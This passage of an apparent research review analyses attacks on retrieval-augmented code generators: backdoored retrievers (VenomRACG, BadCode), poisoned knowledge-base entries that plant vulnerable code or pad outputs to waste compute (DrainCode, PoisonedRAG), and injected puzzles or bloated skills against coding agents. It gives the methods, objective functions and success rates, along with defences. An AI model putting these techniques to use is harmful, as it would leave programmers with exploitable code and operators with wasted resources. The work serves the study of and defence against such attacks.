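The markers were also chosen to be rare in clean code, so that the retriever would not promote clean entries by mistake, but common in vulnerable code, where they would look natural. The attacker then adds a marker to ten vulnerable functions and plants them in the knowledge base. In these tests, the knowledge base held about 22,000 functions, so the planted functions were about 0.05% of its size.

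### Why the earlier attack rarely reached the top five

VenomRACG builds on BadCode, an attack that Sun, Chen and colleagues designed for search engines that show code to programmers (*Backdooring Neural Code Search*, 2023). The BadCode attacker adds poisoned examples to the retriever's training data, but the victim trains the retriever. In one demonstration, the backdoor moved a vulnerable function from thirteenth place to first in the search results. The function came from OAuthLib, a Python library for managing logins, and had a known flaw that could let an outsider crash a website.

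That function was already near the top. In their main tests, Sun and colleagues started with code in the middle of the ranking, and the attack lifted it to the top 11% on average. In a knowledge base of 22,000 functions, that is still only about place 2,500, and just 1.58% of the marked functions reached the top five. When they started in eleventh place, 40.06% reached the top five.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, ten planted functions had to serve well over a thousand queries, so most were not close matches to begin with. BadCode reached the top five for 0.23% to 2.30% of queries, averaging about 0.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak link between the word and the marker. BadCode adds its marker to the end of an existing name and leaves the function's meaning almost intact, so the retriever can keep matching on meaning and learn little about the marker.

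BadCode's choice of markers may also have contributed. The attack selects fragments that are already common in code related to the chosen word, so many clean functions would also contain the marker, and the backdoor would promote them along with the poisoned ones.

### How well did VenomRACG work?

Li and colleagues tested three common words, "given", "file" and "get", each found in 6% to 8% of queries. In the first setting, the attacker could see the knowledge base and chose vulnerable functions that resembled typical entries. In the second, the attacker could not see it and used public code collections as a guide. The attacker had trained the retriever in both settings, so only the knowledge base was hidden in the second.

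The table compares VenomRACG with BadCode. The vulnerability rates are for systems that gave the generator ten retrieved entries.

| Word | Knowledge base | Top five: VenomRACG | Top five: BadCode | GPT-4o vulnerability rate: VenomRACG | BadCode | DeepSeek-R1 vulnerability rate: VenomRACG | BadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | visible | 36.64% | 0.23% | 35.98% | 21.24% | 36.27% | 18.39% |
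| file | visible | 50.04% | 2.30% | 39.27% | 21.82% | 42.21% | 22.04% |
| get | visible | 38.58% | 0.35% | 33.91% | 26.37% | 32.35% | 22.03% |
| given | hidden | 51.29% | 0.23% | 41.44% | 20.71% | 38.71% | 22.62% |
| file | hidden | 39.41% | 1.22% | 29.51% | 21.75% | 24.41% | 20.75% |
| get | hidden | 42.13% | 0.43% | 29.49% | 24.50% | 32.87% | 20.21% |

The 51.29% in the paper's abstract is the result for "given" with the knowledge base hidden. Hiding it did not reduce the attack's success overall, and the success rate was higher for two of the three words. The public collections differed considerably from the knowledge base, with longer and more complex code, so the marker seems to matter more than close similarity to typical entries. With other markers, the top-five rate was between 28% and 52%.

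Planting more functions also helped attackers. For "file", when attackers couldn't see the knowledge base, planting one function put planted code in the top five results for 12% of queries, and planting a hundred did so for 80%. A hundred functions still made up less than half a percent of the knowledge base.

The effect on generated code was smaller than expected from the retrieval rates. The abstract reports that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code in over 40% of targeted cases, but the rate exceeded 40% for only one of the three words. Without any attack, the rate was 17.56% for GPT-4o and 7.56% for DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 baseline looks too low, because the model's rate was 18% to 23% under BadCode, which hardly ever got its code retrieved. Something other than the poisoned entries must explain most of that rise, perhaps a difference in the queries or in the clean code that the retriever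 returned.

BadCode is therefore a more cautious baseline, and VenomRACG raised the vulnerability rate by 4 to 21 percentage points over it. The smallest rise was for "file" queries with the knowledge base hidden, even though the ten retrieved entries included at least one poisoned function for 56% of those queries. As with RAG-Pull, generators often seem to have based their code on the clean entries instead.

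The true effect could be larger, because DeepSeek-R1, which judged all the answers, including its own, made many mistakes. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 had correctly flagged 71.2% of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 22.9% of the safe ones. If its error rates were the same across all the answers, the measured difference between two attacks would be only about half the real difference.

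However, the sample may not be typical. Based on the sample's percentages, the judge flagged 48 of the 100 answers, compared with 29.51% of the full set from which Li and colleagues drew them.

On queries without the chosen word, the doctored retriever found the right function about as well as a clean one, and it evaded the detectors the team tried. Li and colleagues did not report how well it did on queries with the word. It had been trained to match those queries with functions containing the marker, so an operator who tested it on queries about files might notice that it ranked clean functions too low.

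### What each attacker must control

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Access to the embedding model | Malicious code in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Pull, code altered | One entry in the knowledge base | Similarity scores | 0–17% |
| RAG-Pull, query altered | A tool that handles the user's query | Similarity scores | 2–99.6% |
| RAG-Pull, both altered | The tool and one entry | None in principle, if it preserves the characters | 100% |
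| BadCode | Part of the retriever's training data and a few entries | None | About 1% |
| VenomRACG | The retriever the victim installs and a few entries | Full, since the attacker trains it | 37–51% |

The rates come from knowledge bases of very different sizes, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. An attacker who alters only the query needs the malicious code to be in the knowledge base already.

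The most successful form of RAG-Pull is also the hardest to carry out. It requires a programmer to send a request through the attacker's website and the programmer's system to collect the attacker's code. Many programmers type requests directly into an editor, where a prompt-writing website cannot change them. A copied prompt template might put the hidden characters into more requests, because a user could paste it many times, but Stambolic and colleagues did not test that. The attack also fails completely if the operator strips the characters.

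VenomRACG works only if the victim installs an unfamiliar retriever. An operator who uses a hosted embedding service or downloads a model from its original developer would not be exposed unless the attacker had compromised that source. Model hubs give attackers a realistic opportunity, though. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an incident in which malicious models on Hugging Face ran harmful code when someone loaded them. Safer file formats can prevent that, but they do not protect against a retriever that loads normally and ranks the wrong code first. Few developers use the signatures that could confirm where a model came from.

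CodeBERT's age is another reason for doubt, since an operator choosing a retriever today would probably want a newer model. But attackers can tamper with newer models too. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the parameters of two popular embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. For 100 chosen questions on one dataset, the average number of malicious passages in the top five results rose from 1.87 to 4.84. That attack targets particular questions instead of a common word, and the passages were ordinary text, not code.

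An attacker who tampers with the retriever may not need to plant any code. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) built retrievers that favoured unhelpful passages whenever a question contained a chosen word, such as "author" or "how". Answer quality fell by 19 to 31 points on a 100-point scale, although the knowledge base was unchanged. Another version kept returning one existing document that the attacker had selected. These tests used general knowledge questions, but a similar retriever for code could promote vulnerable functions already in the operator's collection.

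VenomRACG seems a more plausible threat than RAG-Pull to operators who install models from unknown publishers, because a single uploaded retriever could affect everyone who adopts it and the attacker doesn't have to intercept queries. Operators who get their models from a trusted source mostly avoid that risk, and RAG-Pull is the more relevant concern for them if their system accepts invisible characters. An attacker who can closely predict the request needs neither attack, as Gadey and colleagues showed with an unmodified retriever and ordinary queries.

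## How does wasting a model's compute differ from corrupting its code?

A poisoned entry can also do harm while leaving the code correct. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published DrainCode, which poisons retrieved code so that the generator keeps writing after it has finished the task. In one example, a programmer asks the generator to complete a short function that returns the first item of a list. The generator does so, then adds other functions that the program never calls.

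A language model stops when it writes the end-of-text token, which marks an answer as complete, or when it reaches the operator's length limit. Each token requires another round of computation, so a longer answer takes more time and energy.

### How DrainCode keeps the generator writing

The attacker adds a short, meaningless sequence of tokens to an ordinary code snippet, inside a comment. As in HACKODE, a search program tunes the sequence using the generator's internals, so the attacker needs white-box access to the generator or to a similar open model. The victim's retriever is a black box to the attacker. The attacker also doesn't know the real requests, so they use a language model to generate a plausible one for each snippet.

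The search tries above all to make the end-of-text token unlikely. Let *x′* be the prompt with the snippet, the added sequence and the invented request, and let *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>end</sup> be the probability of the end-of-text token at the *i*-th of *N* generated positions. The search minimises the average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\text{end}}(x')$$

It averages over every position because the attacker can't tell in advance where an answer would stop.

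The search also tries to make the output more varied. For each token it writes, the model computes a vector called a hidden state, *h*<sub>i</sub>. The search puts these vectors side by side in a matrix and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which tends to be larger when the vectors point in many different directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x') = -\lVert [h_1, h_2, \dots, h_N] \rVert_*$$

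The reasoning is that a more varied output departs from the short answer the model would otherwise have given, and so runs longer.

Finally, the code has to stay correct. Outside a set of positions *T* that the sequence *δ* is meant to affect, the probabilities for the next token must stay close to those for the clean prompt *x*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{attack}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \delta)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for } t \notin T$$

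The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Within that limit, the search minimises the first two quantities together, with *λ* setting the weight of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

These aims conflict where the clean answer would end, because the clean model gives the end-of-text token a high probability there and the attacker wants a low one. That position must therefore be one of the exceptions in *T*. Before it, the limit keeps the model's output roughly the same as the code it would have written anyway, which would explain why the useful code comes before the padding.

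The variety term and the end-of-text term in the search both lengthen answers. For DeepSeek-Coder on one set of tasks, answers averaged 1,024 tokens under the full attack, 607 without the variety term, and 562 without the end-of-text term. With neither term, the sequence was random. Answers still averaged 412 tokens, compared with 314 for clean snippets, so meaningless text in a comment evidently lengthens answers a little by itself.

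### What the attack cost, and what it broke

Wang and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of Python tasks. RepoEval has 373 functions to complete in real GitHub repositories. Odex has 945 shorter problems, with a knowledge base of 34,000 items of library documentation. The team used BM25 as the retriever, planted one to three poisoned entries per query, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives the clean result and then the poisoned one.

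| Generator | Tasks | Pass@1 (%) | Tokens | Seconds | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | RepoEval | 33.1 → 31.9 | 313.8 → 1,023.9 | 15.3 → 43.0 | 3,350 → 8,532 |
| CodeQwen 7B | RepoEval | 29.9 → 28.4 | 456.6 → 995.3 | 22.2 → 41.1 | 5,511 → 8,227 |
| InternLM2 7B | RepoEval | 24.0 → 22.9 | 351.8 → 848.5 | 20.3 → 34.6 | 5,007 → 8,014 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepoEval | 27.0 → 26.4 | 331.3 → 722.4 | 16.3 → 39.4 | 4,035 → 8,116 |
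| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Odex | 31.5 → 31.1 | 83.4 → 889.8 | 3.9 → 36.0 | 734 → 8,086 |
| CodeQwen 7B | Odex | 15.3 → 13.4 | 37.1 → 865.5 | 2.5 → 35.8 | 472 → 7,547 |
| InternLM2 7B | Odex | 17.5 → 16.1 | 85.5 → 997.2 | 10.1 → 40.6 | 2,440 → 8,854 |
| Llama 3 8B | Odex | 34.9 → 33.5 | 47.9 → 852.3 | 5.3 → 35.6 | 610 → 8,007 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of "up to" 85% in latency and 49% in energy use, but those figures are for CodeQwen on RepoEval, which had the smallest energy increase of the eight results. DeepSeek-Coder's latency rose by 182% and its energy use by 155% on RepoEval, and the increases on Odex were larger.

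The multiples depend heavily on the length limit. If clean answers average *ℓ* tokens and the limit is *L*, the attack can lengthen the average answer by at most a factor of *L*/*ℓ*. For DeepSeek-Coder on RepoEval, the attack reached the maximum factor of 3.26. Its answers averaged 1,023.9 tokens, which means that almost every one ran into the limit. The multiple for CodeQwen on Odex was much larger, at 23.3 out of a possible 27.6, mostly because the clean answers were so short.

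An answer that stops at the limit often ends mid-statement and fails to run as it stands. The tests presumably ran only the requested function, so Pass@1 measures that function rather than everything the programmer would have received.

The code's correctness survived fairly well, though not quite as well as the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues put the relative fall in Pass@1 at 1.2% to 4.6%, but CodeQwen's on Odex was 12.4%, or about 18 of the 945 problems. For DeepSeek-Coder on Odex, another of the paper's tables gives a Pass@1 of 28.2% instead of 31.1%, though its length, time and energy figures are identical. The lower number would make the fall about 10%. These are also net figures, so newly correct programs could have offset some broken ones. Even so, the damage is small compared with that from Zhu and colleagues' altered solutions, which broke more than half of the previously correct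 programs.

Openly asking for long code produced shorter answers than LLMEffiChecker, an earlier attack that alters the whole input. When the user's query included an instruction to write a long, fully explained solution, DeepSeek-Coder's RepoEval answers averaged 452 tokens, compared with 641 under LLMEffiChecker.

The attack weakened when the team tuned the sequence on one model and used it against another. On RepoEval, all twelve pairings of different models produced average outputs of 601 to 647 tokens. The paper reports that latency and energy still rose by at least 70%. That holds for Odex, but no RepoEval pairing raised energy use by 70%, and four used less energy than the clean runs. In one of those four, CodeQwen wrote 33% more tokens with 35% less energy. Something unrelated to the attack must have affected the energy readings, so output length is the more dependable measure.

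### Does a length limit help?

An operator's obvious response is to lower the token limit. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder with limits of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and concluded that the attack remained effective at all of them, although their figures are more encouraging for the operator than that conclusion suggests.

| Limit | RepoEval: Pass@1 (%) | RepoEval: energy (joules) | Odex: Pass@1 (%) | Odex: energy (joules) |
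|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1,024 | 33.1 | 3,349.8 | 31.5 | 733.5 |
| Poisoned, 256 | 28.7 | 3,384.6 | 31.1 | 3,882.8 |
| Poisoned, 512 | 28.9 | 4,035.6 | 30.9 | 3,997.4 |
| Poisoned, 1,024 | 31.9 | 8,532.2 | 31.1 | 8,086.0 |
| Poisoned, 2,048 | 29.6 | 14,849.2 | 30.7 | 14,411.4 |

With a limit of 256 tokens, the poisoned system used only 1% more energy on RepoEval than the clean system had used with the higher limit. Latency was still a third higher (20.2 seconds against 15.3) even though the answers were shorter, which is another sign of noisy measurements. On Odex, the same limit halved the energy used under attack but left it at 5.3 times the clean level.

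The difference comes from the length of the clean answers. RepoEval's clean answers averaged 314 tokens, so a limit of 256 left no room for padding, but an Odex answer needed only 83 tokens, so the same limit still allowed it. A single limit for all requests has to fit the longest legitimate answers, which leaves room for waste on short ones. An operator could instead estimate a limit for each request.

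Pass@1 on RepoEval fell to 28.7%, perhaps partly because the low limit cut off answers that would have been correct. The limit would have truncated many clean answers too, and no clean run used it, so the share of the drop due to the attack is unknown.

### Finding the poisoned entries

Wang and colleagues also tested three ways to detect poisoned entries in the knowledge base. A simple classifier based on a model's hidden states classified 37% of the RepoEval entries correctly. A perplexity test, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, was correct for 29%. A fine-tuned version of CodeBERT was the most accurate, at 62%. It detected 68% of the poisoned entries, but about four in ten of the entries it flagged were not poisoned.

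The classifier got most verdicts wrong, but its AUC, the chance that it rates a random poisoned entry as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.75. This means its threshold was badly placed, and moving it should raise the accuracy. Perplexity did fail on RepoEval, where its AUC of 0.41 was below the 0.5 of random guessing. The team explains that a short odd sequence barely changes the score of a large block of code, so scoring each comment separately might work better.

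Checking the output may be easier than checking the knowledge base, but the team left that for future work. If almost every answer based on one snippet stops exactly at the length limit, the operator will be able to see that in the logs.

Programmers might notice the padding too. Three of them rated code samples from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. On Odex, the average verbosity score was 4.63 for clean answers and 4.11 for poisoned ones, with higher scores apparently meaning more concise code. The gap is surprisingly small given that the poisoned answers were at least ten times as long, so perhaps the raters saw trimmed code or were lenient about length.

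### How the two kinds of attack compare

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI partly by what they damage. An integrity violation makes a system produce the results an attacker wants, while an availability breakdown keeps other people from using it promptly and reliably. NIST counts attacks on energy and latency as availability breakdowns. These definitions are for predictive AI, but the distinction carries over well to code generation. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, similarly separates attacks on the length of a model's reasoning from attacks on the correctness of its answers.

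| | Functional corruption | Resource abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Code that fails, can be exploited or loads the attacker's software | Working code that takes more tokens, time and energy to produce |
| Victim | The programmer and, later, the software's users | Whoever pays for the generation, and others waiting for the same hardware |
| Visible symptom | Often none; sometimes a crash or an unfamiliar import | Slow answers, surplus code or high token counts |
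| What tests catch | Broken code, but seldom a missing security check | Nothing, unless they measure cost |
| How long the harm lasts | Until somebody repairs the generated code | Until the operator removes the entry, apart from money already spent and any surplus code the programmer keeps |
| Attacker's gain | Access to a system, stolen data or control of a machine | Usually nothing direct, though a rival's costs may rise or its service may slow down |

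The victim of resource abuse depends on how the service charges. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people use AI tools free or for a fixed subscription, so the company running the tool absorbs the cost of a longer answer. A developer who pays by the token would bear that cost instead. Neither the attacker nor the victim needs to care about the program itself.

One copied vulnerability can be enough to compromise a system, even years after the operator has deleted the poisoned entry, whereas wasted compute matters only when it adds up over many requests. For DeepSeek-Coder on RepoEval, the attack added about 28 seconds and 5,200 joules (1.4 watt-hours) per request. Over a million requests, that is roughly 7,700 hours of processor time and 1,440 kilowatt-hours, or less if the operator handles many requests at once, as large services do. To cause that much waste,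 an attacker needs poisoned entries that many requests will retrieve.

Monitoring for one kind of attack won't necessarily reveal the other. Gadey and colleagues' flawed entries led to answers that used a normal amount of compute, about 1,238 tokens and 5.2 seconds per request, so an alarm for unusual compute use would not have gone off. Similarly, a vulnerability scanner would be unlikely to flag DrainCode's padding.

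Security practitioners take runaway costs seriously. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of AI security risks, covers denial of service, financial loss and degraded service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the category rose from tenth to sixth in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents to compile that list. But the category includes any excessive use of a model, so its rise is only weak evidence about poisoned knowledge bases.

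### Waste in hidden reasoning

DrainCode's padding appears in the answer, where the programmer can see it. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many services hide this reasoning from the user. An attack that lengthens only the reasoning can leave the visible answer almost unchanged.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, wasted models' compute by poisoning a knowledge base with contradictions. A planted document might state that exactly two of three claims are true, then give evidence that supports only one. The model repeatedly tries to reconcile the statement with the evidence. With one such document per question, five commercial models used 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens on average. GPT-5.1's average on one dataset rose from 447 to 3,376.

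Accuracy rose under this attack, from 72% to 81% for GPT-5.1 on those questions, probably because the attacker wrote the correct answer into each planted document. The result does not show that the contradictions themselves are harmless. A real attacker would also have to know both the question and its answer. The questions were about general knowledge, so nobody has shown that the method works on code.

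Telling the model to be concise reduced the multiple from 24.7 to 3.3 for Qwen-Plus, but only from 20.8 to 8.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

Kumar and colleagues instead tested coding agents by planting puzzles that take many small steps to solve. They put the puzzles in a project's README file, its code, or a skill (standing instructions for the agent). The planted text made a trivial feature of the program, such as a colour, depend on the answer, so that the agent had a reason to solve the puzzle. This is prompt injection, unlike DrainCode's attack, which uses a sequence with no readable instruction.

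| Agent | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, poisoned | Other output tokens, clean | Other output tokens, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 729–795 | 2,657 | 7,471–9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 253–622 | 2,495 | 5,314–10,545 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 7,269–9,175 | 182 | 389–1,398 |

Every program passed its unit tests. The largest increase in reasoning was 12.7-fold, although the paper's abstract gives 17. Kumar and colleagues judge Claude Code the most robust because its reasoning grew least, but its other output still rose two- to fourfold. The agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles, so counting only reasoning tokens misses much of the waste.

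### Waste spread over many steps

An agent can also waste tokens by doing unnecessary work. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, rewrote skills to require repeated checks, retries and reports that looked like normal quality control. They tested 50 skills, each with one task, on Claude Code and Codex. For each task, they tried about twenty rewrites and kept the one that used the most tokens. On average, the selected rewrites used 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as the original skills, depending on the model.

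Choosing the run that used the most compute out of many favours runs whose use was high by chance. However, when the team reused ten of the skills on new inputs, the skills kept 92% of their original multiple on average, so chance probably accounts for little of the increase.

In one simple task, GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries of a meditation log into four categories. The poisoned skill raised the number of commands the model ran from 3 to 28 and the cost from $0.21 to $5.41. The total cost for all 50 tasks rose less steeply, from $133 to $464.

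Limiting the length of each reply does little to prevent this kind of waste, because an attack can spread it over many short replies. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes malicious tools that draw an agent into a long series of calls. In a simulated environment, these tools raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed the task. *Clawdrain* (2026) uses a poisoned skill and a script that withholds the final answer until the agent has made a set number of calls.

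Long chains of calls are expensive partly because the agent rereads the conversation at each step. If each of *T* calls adds *a* tokens, the total number of added tokens that the agent reads is

$$a + 2a + \dots + Ta = \frac{a\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples this part of the cost, although providers often charge less for text the model has already processed.

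In these attacks, the user has already installed the skill or connected the tool, so no retriever has to choose a poisoned entry. The attacks still matter for retrieval because agents read documentation and project files as they work, and the README tests show that text in such files can have a similar effect.

### When waste becomes failure

A token limit can turn an attack that wastes compute into one that harms the output. Zheng and Chen stopped each agent once it had written twice as much as its task normally required. Total token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal amount, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks, compared with 80% to 92% under attack without the limit. A poisoned skill mixes unnecessary steps with useful ones, so the agent can reach the limit before it finishes. A limit on DrainCode's output removes mostly padding, because the padding comes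 after the useful code.

Long reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) summarises earlier work on software tasks in which models that reasoned too much got stuck in analysis or gave up early. The planted puzzles may have had a similar effect. On a set of about 50 murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, but Gemini 2.5's rose from 58% to 66%. With so few problems, changes of that size could be due to chance.

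*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single planted document can make a question-answering system refuse to answer a particular query. This attack fits neither category neatly, because a refusal uses little compute and contains no faulty code. It does deprive the user of the service, so in NIST's terms it would be an attack on availability.

Corrupted code can itself waste resources when it runs. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, 2024) uses an infinite loop as the malicious output of a poisoned code-repair model. The attacker there poisons the training data, but a knowledge-base entry could contain the same loop. Generating the loop takes no more compute than usual, but running it wastes the resources of whoever runs the program. An ordinary test that reached the loop would catch it by timing out.

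DrainCode's surplus functions could also cause security problems. They do no harm while nothing calls them, but a programmer who accepts the whole answer keeps unrequested, untested code. Wang and colleagues measured whether the requested code worked but not whether the surplus contained vulnerabilities, so it is unclear how often an attack on compute would also leave unsafe code behind.

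## How much must an attacker know about victims' queries?

Wang and colleagues present DrainCode as more practical than earlier poisoning attacks because its attacker does not need to know what victims will ask. They write that earlier attackers had to choose target queries in advance, craft a poisoned response to each by hand, and know the exact distribution of victims' queries. Their only citation for this is PoisonedRAG by Zou and colleagues, which attacks systems that answer factual questions rather than write code.

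The criticism confuses knowing the exact request one programmer is about to make with knowing what programmers generally ask for. The PoisonedRAG attacker picks specific questions and doesn't need to know what users generally ask. Several attacks on code don't need specific queries, including ImportSnare and VenomRACG, which both appeared before DrainCode.

### Attacking one chosen question

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. Zou and colleagues use the example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with Tim Cook as the false answer. The attacker then builds a text *P* from two parts:

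$$P = S \oplus I$$

The passage *I* is meant to satisfy the generation condition. GPT-4 writes about 30 words that make the false answer look true, such as a short news item about Cook leaving Apple. The attacker checks that a language model gives the false answer when given the passage, and asks GPT-4 for a new one if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average, so the attacker does not have to write anything by hand.

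The string *S* is meant to satisfy the retrieval condition. An attacker who cannot inspect the retriever copies the target question word for word as *S*, because no other text is more similar to it. An attacker with white-box access starts from the question and swaps tokens to raise the retriever's score further.

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, and planted five texts per question. When *S* was a copy of the question, the language model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. The prompt had room for five passages, so the planted texts usually made up most of what the model read.

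Knowing the exact wording accounts for only part of these results. When the team planted the passages without the copied question, the attack still succeeded on 69%, 100% and 57% of the questions. A passage that answers a question about OpenAI's chief executive naturally contains most of the question's words. The copied question alone was a perfect match for the retriever but produced the false answer at most 6% of the time.

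The team also had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways, leaving the planted texts as they were.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of retrieved passages, original | Reworded | Attack success, original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 89% | 70% | 91% | 79% |

Because the attacker planted five texts, the attack could tolerate some of them not being retrieved. Even in the worst case, three or four of the five passages in the average prompt were still poisoned. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded less often even though the poisoned texts were retrieved no less often. The copied question may therefore also help persuade the model, perhaps because a passage that opens with the user's words looks like a direct answer.

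An agent that writes its own search queries is a harder test, because the attacker has to match the agent's words instead of the user's. The attack succeeded against a simple agent of this kind on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions. Zou and colleagues did not separate the effect of the agent's queries from that of its step-by-step reasoning, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

The planted texts had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. Of 1,000 such questions, 0.3% retrieved a poisoned passage, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also means the attack fails if the attacker guesses the wrong question.

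So Wang and colleagues are right that PoisonedRAG needs a target question, but the attacker can get the wording wrong and still usually succeed.

### What each attack assumes

The attacks on code require very different amounts of knowledge. The table goes roughly from the most specific knowledge to the least.

| What the attacker knows | Attack | How the attacker uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
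| The exact query | RAG-Pull, code altered | Tunes invisible characters in the code to match the query | Malicious code in the top five for 0–17% of queries |
| The task, but not the wording | CodePoisonRAG (Gadey and colleagues) | Writes a flawed function for the task | Chosen weakness in 80–93% of answers |
| One programming problem, asked in many ways | HACKODE | Tunes a comment across varied wordings and prompt templates | Flawed code for 58% of unseen inputs, with retrieval assumed |
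| A large sample of similar queries | ImportSnare (Ye and colleagues) | Tunes documents to match proxy queries | Attacker's package imported for 0–96% of queries, depending on package and model |
| One common word | VenomRACG | Trains the retriever to favour marked code when the word appears | Planted code in the top five for 37–51% of queries with the word |
| Only the contents of the knowledge base | Hidden-query test (Lin and colleagues) | Plants vulnerable versions of typical functions | Vulnerable example retrieved for 9–42% of queries with embedding retrieval |

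Attackers who know more about victims' queries do not necessarily succeed more often. RAG-Pull's attacker knows the most about the query but has the worst retrieval rate, because invisible characters are a weak way to make unrelated code match a request. VenomRACG's attacker knows very little but controls the retriever, and the attacker in the hidden-query test plants thousands of entries. An attacker can therefore make up for knowing little about queries with access to the retriever or more planted entries, which a comparison based only on query knowledge would miss.

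DrainCode fits between ImportSnare and VenomRACG. Its attacker has no sample of real queries, but invents a plausible one for each poisoned snippet.

### Rewording a request and changing it

Gadey and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of a request matters by rewording all 85 target queries and leaving the poisoned entries unchanged. The average similarity between a query and its entry fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but every entry still reached the prompt. With Code Llama as the generator, the attack succeeded on 78 queries instead of 79. It succeeded on one fewer query each for input validation and command injection and one more for SQL injection, differences that look like chance.

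PoisonedRAG lost six to twelve percentage points when the questions changed, compared with about one point here, probably because its text contains the original question and part of its advantage therefore depends on that question's wording. By contrast, a flawed log-download function matches requests for log downloads because of what it does. HACKODE, whose hidden sequence has to push the generator towards a specific flawed program, was much more sensitive to prompt changes.

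Changing the task had a far larger effect. The system retrieved a poisoned entry for only eight of the 50 tasks without prepared poison, and it generated vulnerable code for six of those eight. Gadey and colleagues chose the 50 tasks from CyberSecEval, a benchmark for security risks in language models, to cover the same ten types of weakness as their poison.

That choice probably raised the number of hits. Poisoned entries made up 0.7% of the knowledge base, so three entries picked at random would include a poisoned one for about one task in 50. Eight is well above that, which suggests that tasks prone to the same weakness often have similar code. Ordinary programming requests would presumably retrieve poisoned entries less often, since many have nothing to do with databases, file paths or web pages.

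The six successes also have no baseline. In the main experiment, Code Llama produced the relevant weakness in 29% of answers when it had only clean entries. At that rate, about two of the eight answers would have been vulnerable without poisoning.

The two tests cover opposite extremes, a reworded request for exactly the expected function and a request for something the attacker never considered. Many real requests would fall in between. For example, a programmer might want code that lets only administrators download a log file, or that downloads the log for a given date or as a compressed archive. The retriever might still return the poisoned function, but the generator would have to write more of the code itself and might add the missing check. Gadey and colleagues did not test such partial matches, so it is hard to say how far the 78 successes would extend beyond the original 85 functions.

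### Poisoning without seeing the queries

Lin and colleagues ran experiments in which the attacker knew each query, and a hidden-query test in which the attacker could see only the clean knowledge base.

This attacker guesses that victims will ask for common functionality. The attacker clusters the clean functions by the similarity of their embeddings, then selects a fixed proportion of each cluster, starting with the functions nearest the centre, which should be the most typical. For each selected function, the attacker finds the most similar function in a stock of vulnerable code and plants it in the knowledge base. At a proportion of 100%, the attacker plants a vulnerable match for every clean function, which roughly doubles the knowledge base.

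The table gives the results with one retrieved example per prompt. The random-choice column gives the share that would be vulnerable if the retriever ignored the query and picked an entry at random, which is *p*/(1 + *p*) for a poisoning proportion *p*.

| Poisoning proportion | Entries planted (approx.) | Vulnerable examples, embedding | Vulnerable examples, BM25 | Random choice | Code Llama vulnerability rate, embedding |
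|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 2,400 | 9% | 6% | 17% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 4,800 | 18% | 12% | 29% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 7,200 | 27% | 17% | 38% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 9,600 | 35% | 25% | 44% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 12,100 | 42% | 43% | 50% | 0.52 |

Planting 2,400 vulnerable functions raised Code Llama's vulnerability rate by 7 percentage points. When the attacker knew the query, planting a single function raised it by 19 points.

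Lin and colleagues conclude that hiding programmers' intentions makes poisoning much harder. With embedding retrieval, seven planted entries per known query led to a vulnerable example for 42% of queries. An attacker who could not see the queries had to poison the entire knowledge base, about 12,000 entries, to get the same result, so seeing them looks like a very large advantage.

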